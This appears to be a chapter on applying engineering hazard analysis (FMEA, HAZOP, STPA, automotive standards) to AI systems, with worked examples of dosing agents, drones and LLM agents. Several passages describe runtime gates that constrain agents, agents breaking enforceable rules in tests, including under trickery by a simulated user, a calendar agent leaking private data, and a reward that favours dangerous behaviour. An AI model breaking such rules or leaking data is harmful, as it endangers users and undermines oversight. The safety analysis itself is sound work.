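Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and a person has ten conversations a day. That makes 3,650 a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in the year is

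$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3650} \approx 0.31$$

or about 31 per cent. On the hospital's scale, 1 in 10,000 is at the edge of the lowest occurrence rating, "failure unlikely". A frequency of 31 per cent gets the highest, "failures inevitable". With severity at 8 and detection at 10, the risk priority number would be about 80 per conversation or 800 per user per year, for the same assistant.

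The 31 per cent figure is unreliable because one person's conversations aren't independent. People return to the same worries and describe them in the same words. If the assistant mishandles a question about stopping a particular medicine, someone who takes that medicine may ask it every week, while most users never will.

In an extreme example, a million users each have ten conversations a day. In the first version, every conversation carries the same independent 1 in 10,000 risk of dangerous advice. In the second, one user in 1,000 gets dangerous advice in a tenth of their conversations, and the others never get any. The average risk per conversation is the same in both.

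| Over one year | Independent | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| Users who have at least one | About 306,000 | 1,000 |
| Average for each of those users | 1.2 | 365 |

Assuming independence overstates how many people encounter the problem and understates how often the worst-affected people encounter it. The number of people matters a great deal for an acute harm, but the last row matters more for a chronic one.

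The risk may also change as a person keeps using the assistant. Someone who accepts a false claim may base later questions on it, and an assistant that stores notes about its users may save the claim and use it in later conversations. The average rate across all users can also change if the questions they ask after launch differ from those in the tests.

Some chronic harms occur without any component failing. The hospital doctors who lost the ability to calculate doses may have received a correct answer every time, in which case an FMEA team would count no failures in two years of use.

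### HAZOP and its guide words

HAZOP doesn't need failure rates, and its focus on deviations makes it a better fit than FMEA for a component that can go wrong without breaking. The chemical industry developed it in the 1970s. A team takes one section of a plant, picks a quantity such as flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", is a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and remedies.

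Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted HAZOP in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* and tried it on an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection model. They separately analyzed the whole robot, the model's development process, and the model's internal layers.

| Level | Deviation | Possible result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
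| Whole robot | No action | Erratic path | No camera data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Someone mislabelled the training images | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Wrong feature extraction | Wrong output | Unsuitable settings | Use explanation tools to locate the fault |

The development level is the most useful addition because it has a team examine how people collected and labelled the images, which gives the team something to fix. A team that looked only at the robot could stop at "the model misclassified the dock". Qi and colleagues also added guide words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered.

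Some of these guide words are less useful than the originals. "More flow" helps because the plant has a design value for flow, and the team can ask what happens above it. "Wrong output" does not help the team work out what the model will get wrong and when. A team could usefully discuss "more reassurance" for a chat assistant, but the assistant's developers may never have decided how much reassurance is right.

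Choosing the words takes judgement. Qi and colleagues concede that experts may use different words for the same cause, and their way of linking the three levels works only if the words match. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) adds that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations can grow very large. The robot study shows that a team can fill in the tables, but it doesn't compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP.

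### Khlaaf's framework for code-writing models

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to a general-purpose AI product. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues developed the framework at OpenAI for Codex, a language model trained on public code.

The hazard analysis of Codex began with tests of what the model could do. Hazard analysis usually comes before testing, but it assumes that engineers already know a system's abilities and the ways it fails, and with Codex they didn't. The model handled relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It could often write a single function but not a program spread over several modules.

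The team then defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. It rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), using scales based on an American military safety standard. A table converts each pair of ratings into a decision.

A pair such as 2B keeps the severity visible, unlike a risk priority number. Code that encodes bias was first rated 2B, which means "unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately". Controls such as usage policies and blocked outputs lowered the rating to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior managers. Codex's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs was also rated 2B before controls and 2C after.

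Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazard of Codex helping someone build a weapons system as 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex couldn't yet write such complex software. That rating no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, so they prescribe continuous evaluation. They expected limits on usage and on the code Codex could generate to change the rating to 3E. They don't explain in the entry why these limits would reduce the severity rather than the probability, and both ratings lead to the same decision.

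Some of the listed hazards could become chronic. For example, novice programmers may learn less well, and developers may trust the model so much that they stop checking its output. But the published entries rate probability with a letter and don't specify whether it is per piece of code, per programmer or per year, so there is no place to record that a hazard grows with use.

Later work includes a wider form of FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers data, tools and organisations as well as models, with signals that could reveal each failure. An entry might concern a change in the documents a model retrieves, or staff who don't know whom to alert. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) instead collects failure modes from reports of real incidents. This replaces some guesswork with evidence, but only after someone has suffered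 harm and reported it.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to speed up STPA for an app that recommends walking trails. With the model's help they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Listing the hazards cost less than two dollars, and they then merged them into 50 under human supervision. They say they wouldn't have thought of some of the hazards, such as the app sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

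The list also shows the drawbacks of generating hazards with little effort. It contains 50 hazards, at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. One of them is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which describes a missing solution, something Leveson and Thomas's rules for stating hazards are meant to exclude. Hong and colleagues designed controls for three of the 50, so people still had to choose which hazards to work on.

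### Harm without malfunction in road vehicles

The car industry has a separate standard for systems that cause harm while working as built. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip in a brake controller. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies, in which the specification left something out or a component built to the specification doesn't perform well enough.

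An insufficiency may do no harm until the vehicle meets a triggering condition. Martelaro and colleagues mention vision systems that couldn't tell trucks from the sky, with fatal results. The insufficiency is the limited ability to distinguish the two, and the triggering condition is a truck crossing in front of a sky of similar brightness. The two concepts directly address FMEA's difficulty with wrong outputs that can occur even when the camera and computer are both working perfectly.

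*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains how engineers apply the standard. They define where and when the vehicle is supposed to operate, look for triggering conditions there, and turn those conditions into test scenarios. They also consider foreseeable misuse. As with any testing, this covers only the conditions that engineers or their tools identify.

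ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. It adds guidance on training data, deriving safety requirements for a model, and monitoring vehicles in use. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, though an annex gives an STPA example. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned an acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

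In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge left in a car battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, at worst, gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. Their design adds a simple non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Engineers can assess the monitor under ISO 26262 in the ordinary way. Skoglund and colleagues point out that safety still depends partly on the model unless the monitor can catch every way the model fails.

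Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 covers chronic harm as such. ISO limits ISO/PAS 8800 to undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle. If drivers lose skill through years of assisted driving, an analysis could include that as a cause of a later crash, but the lost skill wouldn't count as a loss in its own right. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that "exposure" in ISO 26262 means occurrence, one of three components of risk alongside severity and controllability. It doesn't measure a driver's cumulative exposure to an influence.

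ISO 21448 sets no time limit in its definition of functional insufficiency, so an analyst could try to stretch it to cover drivers' gradual loss of skill. The lack of driving practice would be a gap in the specification, and two years of use would be its triggering condition. But the usual tests only cover a limited period. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint before the scenario finishes or times out. A car could pass every such test even if its driver gradually lost the ability to drive.

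## What changes when the controller's behaviour is learned

STPA is better than FMEA at analysing a model that gives a wrong answer even though every part works, but Leveson and Thomas wrote their STPA handbook with human operators and programmed machines in mind. A learned controller, which gets its rule for choosing actions from training rather than from engineers, differs from both.

A learned controller hardly affects step 1. Losses and hazards describe the whole system and the people around it, so a team can write them without knowing how the controller works. The later steps are harder because analysts need to know which commands the controller can give and why it might give a bad one.

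### A control algorithm nobody can read

In step 4, the team explains how each unsafe control action could come about. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) has analysts ask why the controller might believe something false and why its control algorithm might fail to enforce a constraint. For a programmed insulin pump, engineers can answer the second question by reading the code. If the controller is a learned agent, they have only the numbers that training produced, and they can't tell when the agent will give a dose by reading them.

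STPA has always had to deal with human controllers, whose reasoning nobody can read. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts language-model agents as controllers alongside people, teams and computer programs. Analysts can't read the control algorithm of either a pilot or a language model, but they can ask the pilot, look up the procedure and draw on decades of knowledge about how pilots err. The Moscow crew's mistake, for example, is easy to understand once explained. A learned controller's errors can depend on details that a person would ignore, such as the barely visible change to the liver scan. A language model will explain its actions if asked, but the explanation is another output of the same training and may not describe what produced them.

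The analysis still works when the controller's behaviour is learned, but it gives less detail. A team can write the scenario "the agent sets a dose although recent readings show falling blood sugar" and derive a constraint from it. But the team can't identify what inside the agent would cause this, so it can't correct the cause as it would correct a line of code.

### Beliefs nobody can inspect

In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2018) describes a process model as containing the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that should hold among its variables. Engineers could trace the Mars lander's false belief to a stored signal from its legs, but a learned controller may have no stored value that corresponds to a belief.

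The pump scenario with the pen injection assumed that the agent keeps a count of the insulin it has given. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may not. It takes in recent readings and doses and produces the next dose. Any estimate it has of the insulin still working is spread across unlabelled internal numbers. Interpretability researchers look for such estimates, but a team can't rely on finding one.

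How much this matters depends on what information reaches the agent. If nobody reports the injection, even a well-trained agent can't allow for it until blood sugar starts to fall, and the scenario stands as written. If the patient does report it, a team analysing ordinary software would check that the program adds the amount to its total. A team analysing a learned agent knows only that the agent receives the number, so the team has to run the agent with and without the report, for different patients and times of day, and see whether the dose changes.

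### Too many actions to list

In step 3, analysts take the commands one at a time and consider the four ways each could be unsafe. This works for the pump's agent because it has only a few commands. But a drone's controller adjusts its outputs continuously, and an assistant that can send emails has one command, "send", whose content can be almost any text. Even if every email had exactly 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be $10^{150}$ possible emails.

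A team can't apply step 3 literally, because it would never finish assessing every output separately. The usual solution is to group outputs by what they do, such as "avoid an obstacle" or "tell someone about an appointment", and then write unsafe control actions as before. The drawback is that the analysts choose these groups themselves. The drone has no command called "avoid an obstacle", and its training may not have divided the task in the same way.

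### Behaviour that changes with context and version

A model learns from one mix of situations and then meets another. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital's prescribing assistant gets 1 per cent of doses wrong for adults and 20 per cent for children. If children make up 2 per cent of the test cases, the measured error rate is

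$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.0138$$

or about 1.4 per cent. On a ward where 60 per cent of the patients are children, it is

$$0.40 \times 0.01 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.124$$

or about 12 per cent, with exactly the same model. The hospital could have foreseen this by measuring the error rate separately for each age group. It can't do so for a kind of patient that is missing from the tests, because it has no error rate to look up.

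Ordinary software also fails in contexts its developers didn't expect, as the Mars lander's did. But engineers who think of a new context can read ordinary software's code to find out what it would do there, while with a learned controller they have to run it in that context.

Retraining a model may change every parameter in it, so developers can't list the behaviours affected in the way that programmers who change a function can list the other functions that use it. The new version may get a dose wrong that the old one got right. It may also be able to do more than the existing safeguards were designed for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy as a hazard in its own right. One of its constraints is that the system must detect such a mismatch and then either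 strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

Changes of context and version weaken the analysis more than the other difficulties do. The hazards and unsafe control actions are still valid on a new ward or for a new version, as long as the commands are the same. But if a team has concluded from tests that the agent satisfies a constraint, it can't assume that the conclusion still holds after the change, and the four steps don't include a check for this.

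Researchers have tried to make up for these gaps by analysing the model's training, running experiments to find loss scenarios, and enforcing constraints in ordinary software outside the model.

### Analysing the people who train the model

Qi and colleagues, whose HAZOP study of the underwater robot had a separate level for the model's development, made a similar change to STPA in 2023. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and proposed a version called DeepSTPA. Analysts using it extend the control structure to the model's whole development, starting with data collection, and describe what the model's layers do so that they can trace errors to their causes. Qi and colleagues tried it on an automatic emergency braking system.

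The change to the control structure is easiest to see with the insulin pump. The entries below are invented.

| Controller | What it controls | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Patient records used for training | Include or leave out a group of patients | Number of records for each group |
| Developers | Training | Set the reward and choose the simulated patients | Scores during training |
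| Developers | The agent in use | Release or withdraw a version | Test results, reports from patients |

The team can take these commands through steps 3 and 4 like any others. One unsafe control action would be "The developers release a version of the agent when its training included no patients who also inject insulin by hand [H-1]." In a possible loss scenario, the developers built their simulated patients from a clinical trial that excluded people who inject by hand. They tested the agent on the same simulated patients, so it scored well, and they believed it was ready. The constraint is that before releasing a version, developers must compare the patients in the training data with the people who will wear the pump.

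An analyst can ask the developers what they believe and read their procedures, and their list of commands is short. None of this was true of the agent in the earlier scenarios. Extending the control structure to include the developers lets the team apply STPA to the kind of controller the method was designed for.

The reward should be analysed in the same way. Rismani and colleagues list a badly designed reward among the causes of overdoses, and an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent gains a point for each hour that blood sugar stays in the target range, loses a point for each hour below it and scores nothing for each hour above it. A cautious agent keeps blood sugar in range for 20 hours a day and above it for four, so it scores 20. A more aggressive agent keeps it in range for 22 hours, above for one and below for one, so it scores 21. Training will favour the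 aggressive agent, although the hour of low blood sugar could kill the patient. The developers gave an unsafe command when they set that reward, and anyone on the team could have caught it by doing this arithmetic.

Hong and colleagues applied the same idea to their trail-recommendation app, analysing the command data scientists use to change the app's language model or its instructions. One unsafe control action is upgrading to a new model without a thorough check. In the loss scenario, the data scientists trust the new version's improvements and don't examine how it works with the service that supplies the trail data.

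Analysing the training process has two limits. A careful process makes a good model more likely, but developers can follow every constraint and still produce an agent that gives one patient a strange dose. A hospital that buys its assistant from another company may be unable to see the training data. The part of DeepSTPA that describes the model's layers probably suits fewer kinds of model, because an engineer can assign a rough function to some layers of a network that finds objects in images, but this is much harder for a large language model.

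### Finding loss scenarios by experiment

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) keep STPA's losses, hazards and constraints but look for loss scenarios by testing the trained agent. They demonstrate this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Their first hazard, H-1, is that the drone comes closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle.

The analysts replace the control structure with a breakdown of the mission. The agent learns the whole flight as one task, and nobody can separate the part of the network that avoids trees from the part that lands. The analysts can still divide the flight into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing) and test each in isolation. For obstacle avoidance, they start the drone at a fixed distance from a tree and require it to reach the same distance on the other side.

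In step 3, the phase takes the place of a command. Senczyszyn and colleagues treat "obstacle avoidance" as the control action and give one example of each type of unsafe control action. The agent may fail to avoid an obstacle, take avoiding action when nothing is there, act too late, or act with too little force. They list too little force under wrong duration, whereas in the handbook a command of the wrong size counts as one that is dangerous to give.

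To find loss scenarios, they disturb the conditions and watch what happens. The method allows for disturbances to the sensors (noise, delay and a partly blocked view), to the motors (noise and a slow response) and to the surroundings (wind, fog and moving obstacles). The drone study reports on wind and the arrangement of trees. A cluster of three trees in still air reduced the success rate from 100 to 90 per cent. Wind had a larger effect:

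| Wind speed | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the drone taking avoiding action that was too strong or too weak. This describes what the drone did but doesn't explain why. They acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes.

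In the last stage, the analysts fed the findings back into training by adding practice at each wind speed and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results to future work, so the study doesn't show whether retraining made the drone safer. Retraining also produces a new version of the controller, so the analysts have to repeat all the tests. If they train the drone on the same wind speeds they test it on, a better score may show only that it has learned those conditions.

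### What 20 runs can establish

The confidence intervals in the table aren't in the paper. They come from the standard exact method for a proportion, and each gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 20 successes out of 20, the lower end is the success rate $p$ at which a perfect score would still happen 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$p^{20} = 0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

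A drone that fails about once in six flights could therefore have produced the perfect score in still air. Senczyszyn and colleagues would need about 370 successes in a row to show, by the same standard, that the drone fails less than once in 100 flights, and about 3,700 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000.

Twenty runs at each wind speed are enough to find a large problem. Successes fell from 19 at 4.5 m/s to 11 at 9 m/s. If wind made no difference between those speeds, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 such comparisons. The further drop to 8 at 18 m/s could easily be chance. An analyst can learn a lot about loss scenarios from an experiment this small, but not enough to declare the drone safe.

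Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles don't vary in size. At that speed, the true failure rate could be as high as one in four. The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in still air, so H-1 occurred even though the success rate was 100 per cent. The success rate measured only whether the drone got past the tree.

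The number of simulated flights needed grows quickly as more conditions are tested. The method lists eight kinds of disturbance. With five levels of each, there would be $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations, and running each 20 times would take nearly eight million simulated flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on the most critical conditions, but this helps only to the extent that analysts can identify them. Each run also covers only a few moments of one flight, so this kind of test would suit acute harms much better than chronic ones.

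### Enforcing a constraint outside the model

A hospital that can't predict what its assistant will suggest can still set up its pharmacy software to reject any prescription above a maximum dose. Engineers can read this rule, and it works the same way whatever the assistant has learned.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a neural network that flies an aircraft. It uses the analysis to write safety requirements for a separate system that keeps the network within limits during flight.

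Hong and colleagues recommend the same approach for everyday software. They treat the language model in their trail app as an unreliable component and use STPA to design controllers around it. For each hazard, they look for ways to prevent it, make it less likely, stop it from leading to a loss, or reduce the damage. With a language model's help, they generated 10 to 15 designs per hazard. They then applied steps 3 and 4 to the controllers they chose, since safeguards can fail too. One controller was a dashboard for monitoring the app, and they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

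Hong and Kästner later worked with Doshi and others to carry this through to a rule that a computer can check. The example in their paper, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), is an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software through tools. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. The user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleague and mentions the appointment.

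Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA that goes from stakeholders and losses to dangerous behaviour, and from there to requirements. The constraint develops like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | The user's private information leaks. |
| Hazard | The agent's emails contain private information. |
| Requirement | Emails about an event must contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it. |
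| Specification | An event's details, and anything derived from them, are private to people not attending it. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. |
| Enforced rule | Block private data from reaching the email tool. |

The step from requirement to specification matters most. To apply the requirement, somebody has to judge what counts as private, and a second language model checking the emails might fail to flag an appointment title that reveals an illness. The specification replaces that judgement with a check of whether the calendar lists the recipient as attending the event. The colleague isn't attending the medical appointment, so its details can't go to him, and the rule would treat a dental appointment the same way.

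To enforce the rule, software outside the agent intercepts each tool call before it runs. The software must identify which data are private, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool label the data it returns. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The software blocks data labelled "private" from any tool that sends information outside. If data are labelled "unsure", the software prompts the user.

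The word "derived" causes the most difficulty. A language model receives its input as one long text, and any part of that text may influence what it writes. Once the agent has listed the user's events, any email it writes could contain something derived from a private event. The strictest rule would forbid all emails after that, which would make the agent useless for this job. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or restricting it to approved templates. Even "Could we move our meeting to three?" reveals that something has come up at noon, so somebody has to decide that revealing this much is acceptable.

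Doshi and colleagues checked the design with Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data ended up in an outside email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify attendees. This result applies only to the logical description and to sequences up to that length, and it assumes the labels are correct. The researchers had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls.

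### How many constraints a rule can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, built such checks for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They collected 126 requirements for the three systems and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74 per cent). Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

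They then ran the agents on test tasks with and without the checks. The agents' instructions included all the requirements, but without the checks the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. The highest figure came from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to trick the agent. On the airline tasks, the rate was 52 per cent with the language model GPT-4o and 20 per cent with the newer GPT-5, and models released since may do better.

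With the checks in place, the agents broke none of these rules, but that was guaranteed because the checks reject every call that breaks one. The result therefore isn't evidence about harm in general. The agents' task performance is more informative, and it didn't get worse. The car assistant completed 72 per cent of its tasks with the checks and 59 per cent without. The gains on the airline tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Hong, She and colleagues think the checks may have helped because each rejection came with an explanation, and the agent could then try something else.

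Code could enforce 34 of the 57 medical requirements, a smaller share than of the other requirements. The medical agent had no existing policy, so a language model wrote one, partly using an automated form of STPA. The team did not write ten of the 34 enforceable rules because it lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right units for each drug.

The remaining requirements concern the agent's manner, invented facts, following procedures in order, and common sense. Many chronic harms probably fall into this group. If an assistant gradually makes its users dependent by reassuring them too much, no single message breaks a rule that code could check.

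A gate is a program that allows or blocks each action before it happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically which rules a gate can enforce. It can enforce a daily cap on the money an assistant sends to one person, because it can add up the payments and block any that would exceed the cap. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can't recall a payment after the money has gone, and blocking the payment would also stop an assistant that was about to confirm.

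In STPA's terms, a gate can stop a dangerous command but can't supply a missing one. The calendar agent, for example, must also notify all attendees whenever it changes an event. A gate could block all its other actions until it sends the emails, but the agent might stop without sending them. The developers could instead replace the two tools with one that changes the event and notifies attendees in a single step.

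Some rules also depend on judgement, and a gate can enforce them only as accurately as that judgement is made. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The gate can check the list exactly, but another model usually has to decide whether the text contains personal information. If developers make that model stricter, it misses less personal information but blocks more harmless emails. Its error rates may also change in use, because an agent responds to a blocked email by trying something different. The gate itself then causes a distribution shift, and tests of the agent without the gate may not predict how the two behave together.

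The checking software can also have faults. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports tests of a checker that uses the proof-checking language Lean. The checker held back 1,702 tool calls, including 72 that had valid inputs and broke no rule but ran into faults in an adapter. A team should therefore include the checker in the control structure and ask what happens when it wrongly blocks an urgent command.

### Situations nobody thought to test

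A gate gives assurance even in untested situations, but only about the rules written into it. If the airline's software blocks the cancellation of a flight that has already left, it will do so however strangely the customer phrases the request. The gate does nothing about dangers that its rules don't cover. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments, which can miss rare cases and anything that the simulation leaves out.

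All three methods could miss the unreported pen injection. Developers who have never heard of patients combining a pen with a pump won't look for such patients in the training data. Analysts who test the agent with noisy sensors and late readings won't simulate a second source of insulin. A gate that limits the amount of insulin in the patient's body will count only recorded doses. Somebody has to think of the injection first, for example by asking in step 2 how the agent would receive information about insulin from other sources.

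The team can rely less on predicting every cause of harm if it sets limits that apply whatever the cause. A cap on the insulin the pump may deliver in any four hours would reduce the harm from a stale reading, a badly chosen reward or an error that nobody has imagined. But the cap has to allow enough insulin for a large meal, and that amount could cause a patient who has already injected a full dose by hand to collapse.

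## Choosing losses and system boundaries for AI products

In STPA's first step, a team lists losses, draws the system boundary and states hazards. A team working on an insulin pump can do this fairly quickly, because the pump has only one job and everyone involved agrees that it must not kill the patient. For many AI products this step is the hardest. People disagree about which outcomes count as losses, and a chat assistant or an image generator has no fixed use that the team could use to decide where the system ends. A hand-written program that millions of people used for whatever they liked would raise the same problems, so learned behaviour isn't the cause.

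Mistakes in step 1 carry through the whole analysis. In the later steps, the team looks only for ways the hazards on its list could occur, so if it leaves out a loss, it will find the scenarios that lead to that loss only by luck.

Rismani and colleagues changed this step the most when they adapted STPA into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They analysed two other products besides the insulin pump.

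### Three products and three kinds of loss

The second product, which a Dutch hospital is developing, is an early warning system for premature babies. It uses linear regression, a simple method that adds up weighted measurements, to estimate a baby's risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that begins after the first week of life. Doctors struggle to catch it early because the symptoms resemble those of other conditions and laboratory tests detect it only once it is well advanced. They often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects. The system was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors didn't act on.

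The third product is a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. A filmmaker uses it to draw a storyboard, the sequence of sketches that shows a client what a video will look like.

| Product | Losses | Where the boundaries lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury, time, the doctor's reputation, privacy | Data collection; model development; use on the ward |
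| Insulin dosing | Death or injury, quality of life, efficiency, money | The running pump; design of the agent; patient care |
| Storyboarding | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation | Training data; building the model into a product; the filmmaker's work |

Each product has three boundaries, and Rismani and colleagues drew a control diagram for each, making nine in all.

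The losses fall into three classes. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when the product doesn't work as well as people need, or when somebody loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are other harms to people or groups, such as loss of privacy or autonomy. The storyboarding list contains no safety-critical losses, so an analyst who looked only for deaths and injuries would have found none to analyse.

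Rismani and colleagues draw on value-sensitive design to find losses of the third class. In this approach, designers ask what the people affected by a technology care about and look for conflicts between those values. One such conflict arises in the storyboarding tool, where the company protects its reputation by blocking any picture that might contain adult content. With a strict filter, an artist who works with the nude figure can't use the tool, but a looser filter lets through more pictures that would embarrass the company. A team that listed only damage to the company's reputation as a loss would see no reason to avoid the strict setting.

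Their guideline also tells analysts to consult regulations and published lists of algorithmic harms. It suggests four to six losses and sets a maximum of ten.

The list of losses depends heavily on whose values the team collects. For the storyboarding case, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with artists and interviewed people who develop text-to-image models. The analysis identified sexual images of real people made without their consent, a well-known abuse of these tools. But the six losses don't include harm to the person pictured, and the reputations they cover are those of the artists and developers. In the sepsis case, one hazard is that the developers don't properly check the model for fairness, yet the list of losses doesn't include unequal treatment of babies.

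Rismani and colleagues accept that PHASE can't force an analyst to be thorough, but argue that writing the losses down first makes omissions visible, so that others can challenge them. The two gaps above support this argument, since anyone can find both by reading the published lists. But someone still has to read the lists and object, and the person in the picture is unlikely to be at the meeting.

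### Where the system ends

The system boundary should enclose what the designers can control. The developers whom Rismani and colleagues consulted said they had little insight into what a model learns internally and little control over it. They did control the data, design choices, tests and filters. Rismani and colleagues therefore draw boundaries around the work of developing and using the model, where people make decisions they could make differently, rather than around the model.

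In the sepsis case, one hazard in the data-collection boundary is that the training data include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they suspect sepsis. A model trained on their records would learn that babies who have had the test are at high risk. It would score well on past cases but be useless as an early warning, because it would be detecting the doctor's suspicion. An engineer who examined only the model could easily miss the problem, since the model's arithmetic would be correct, but the people who choose the data can fix it by leaving out the test.

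The choice of boundary can also hide a social harm. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the running pump, they found no unsafe control actions directly related to social or ethical risks. They identified the risk that the simulated patients leave out some groups only when they analysed the design of the pump's agent.

General-purpose products are harder to bound because users keep finding new uses for them. Rismani and colleagues considered "use of the demo" as a boundary for the text-to-image tool but rejected it as too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one output, the pictures for a client's video. One hazard is that the video spreads false and harmful information, and with this boundary the team can identify three places to prevent it: the filmmaker's descriptions, the filters, and the decision to publish.

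A narrow boundary drawn around one use leaves out all the others. A company whose chat assistant helps people with homework, tax returns and grief would need a separate analysis for each use, and it couldn't list them all. It can handle some hazards for many uses at once, through the training data or filters that apply to every conversation. For the rest, it has to choose which uses to analyse, perhaps starting with the most common ones and the ones that could do the most damage. PHASE offers little help with that choice. It lets the analyst decide how many boundaries to draw and advises covering every point of control that matters for the listed losses.

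Splitting a product into several boundaries could also recreate the problem STPA is meant to solve, where each part looks fine on its own. Rismani and colleagues reply that the boundaries share commands and feedback, so analysts can follow a hazard from one to the next. Their storyboarding entries can be linked this way. The product team designs a data filter with English in mind, and it removes too much material in other languages. The model then learns from few pictures of Tamil weddings, for example. A filmmaker asks for one, gets something unconvincing and can't deliver what the client wanted. An analyst who looked only at the filmmaker's work would probably blame the wording of the request.

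### Advice that becomes a command

In an ordinary control structure, each part has a fixed place in the hierarchy. The pump's agent, for example, commands the pump and never takes commands from it. AI products don't always fit this pattern, and Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of how the sepsis system is used on the ward to show why.

In the first version, doctors may ignore the alarm. The doctor is at the top of the diagram and has two commands, to order a blood test and to diagnose and treat the baby. The alarm is feedback to the doctor. In the second version, the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm. The warning system moves to the top and the alarm becomes a third command.

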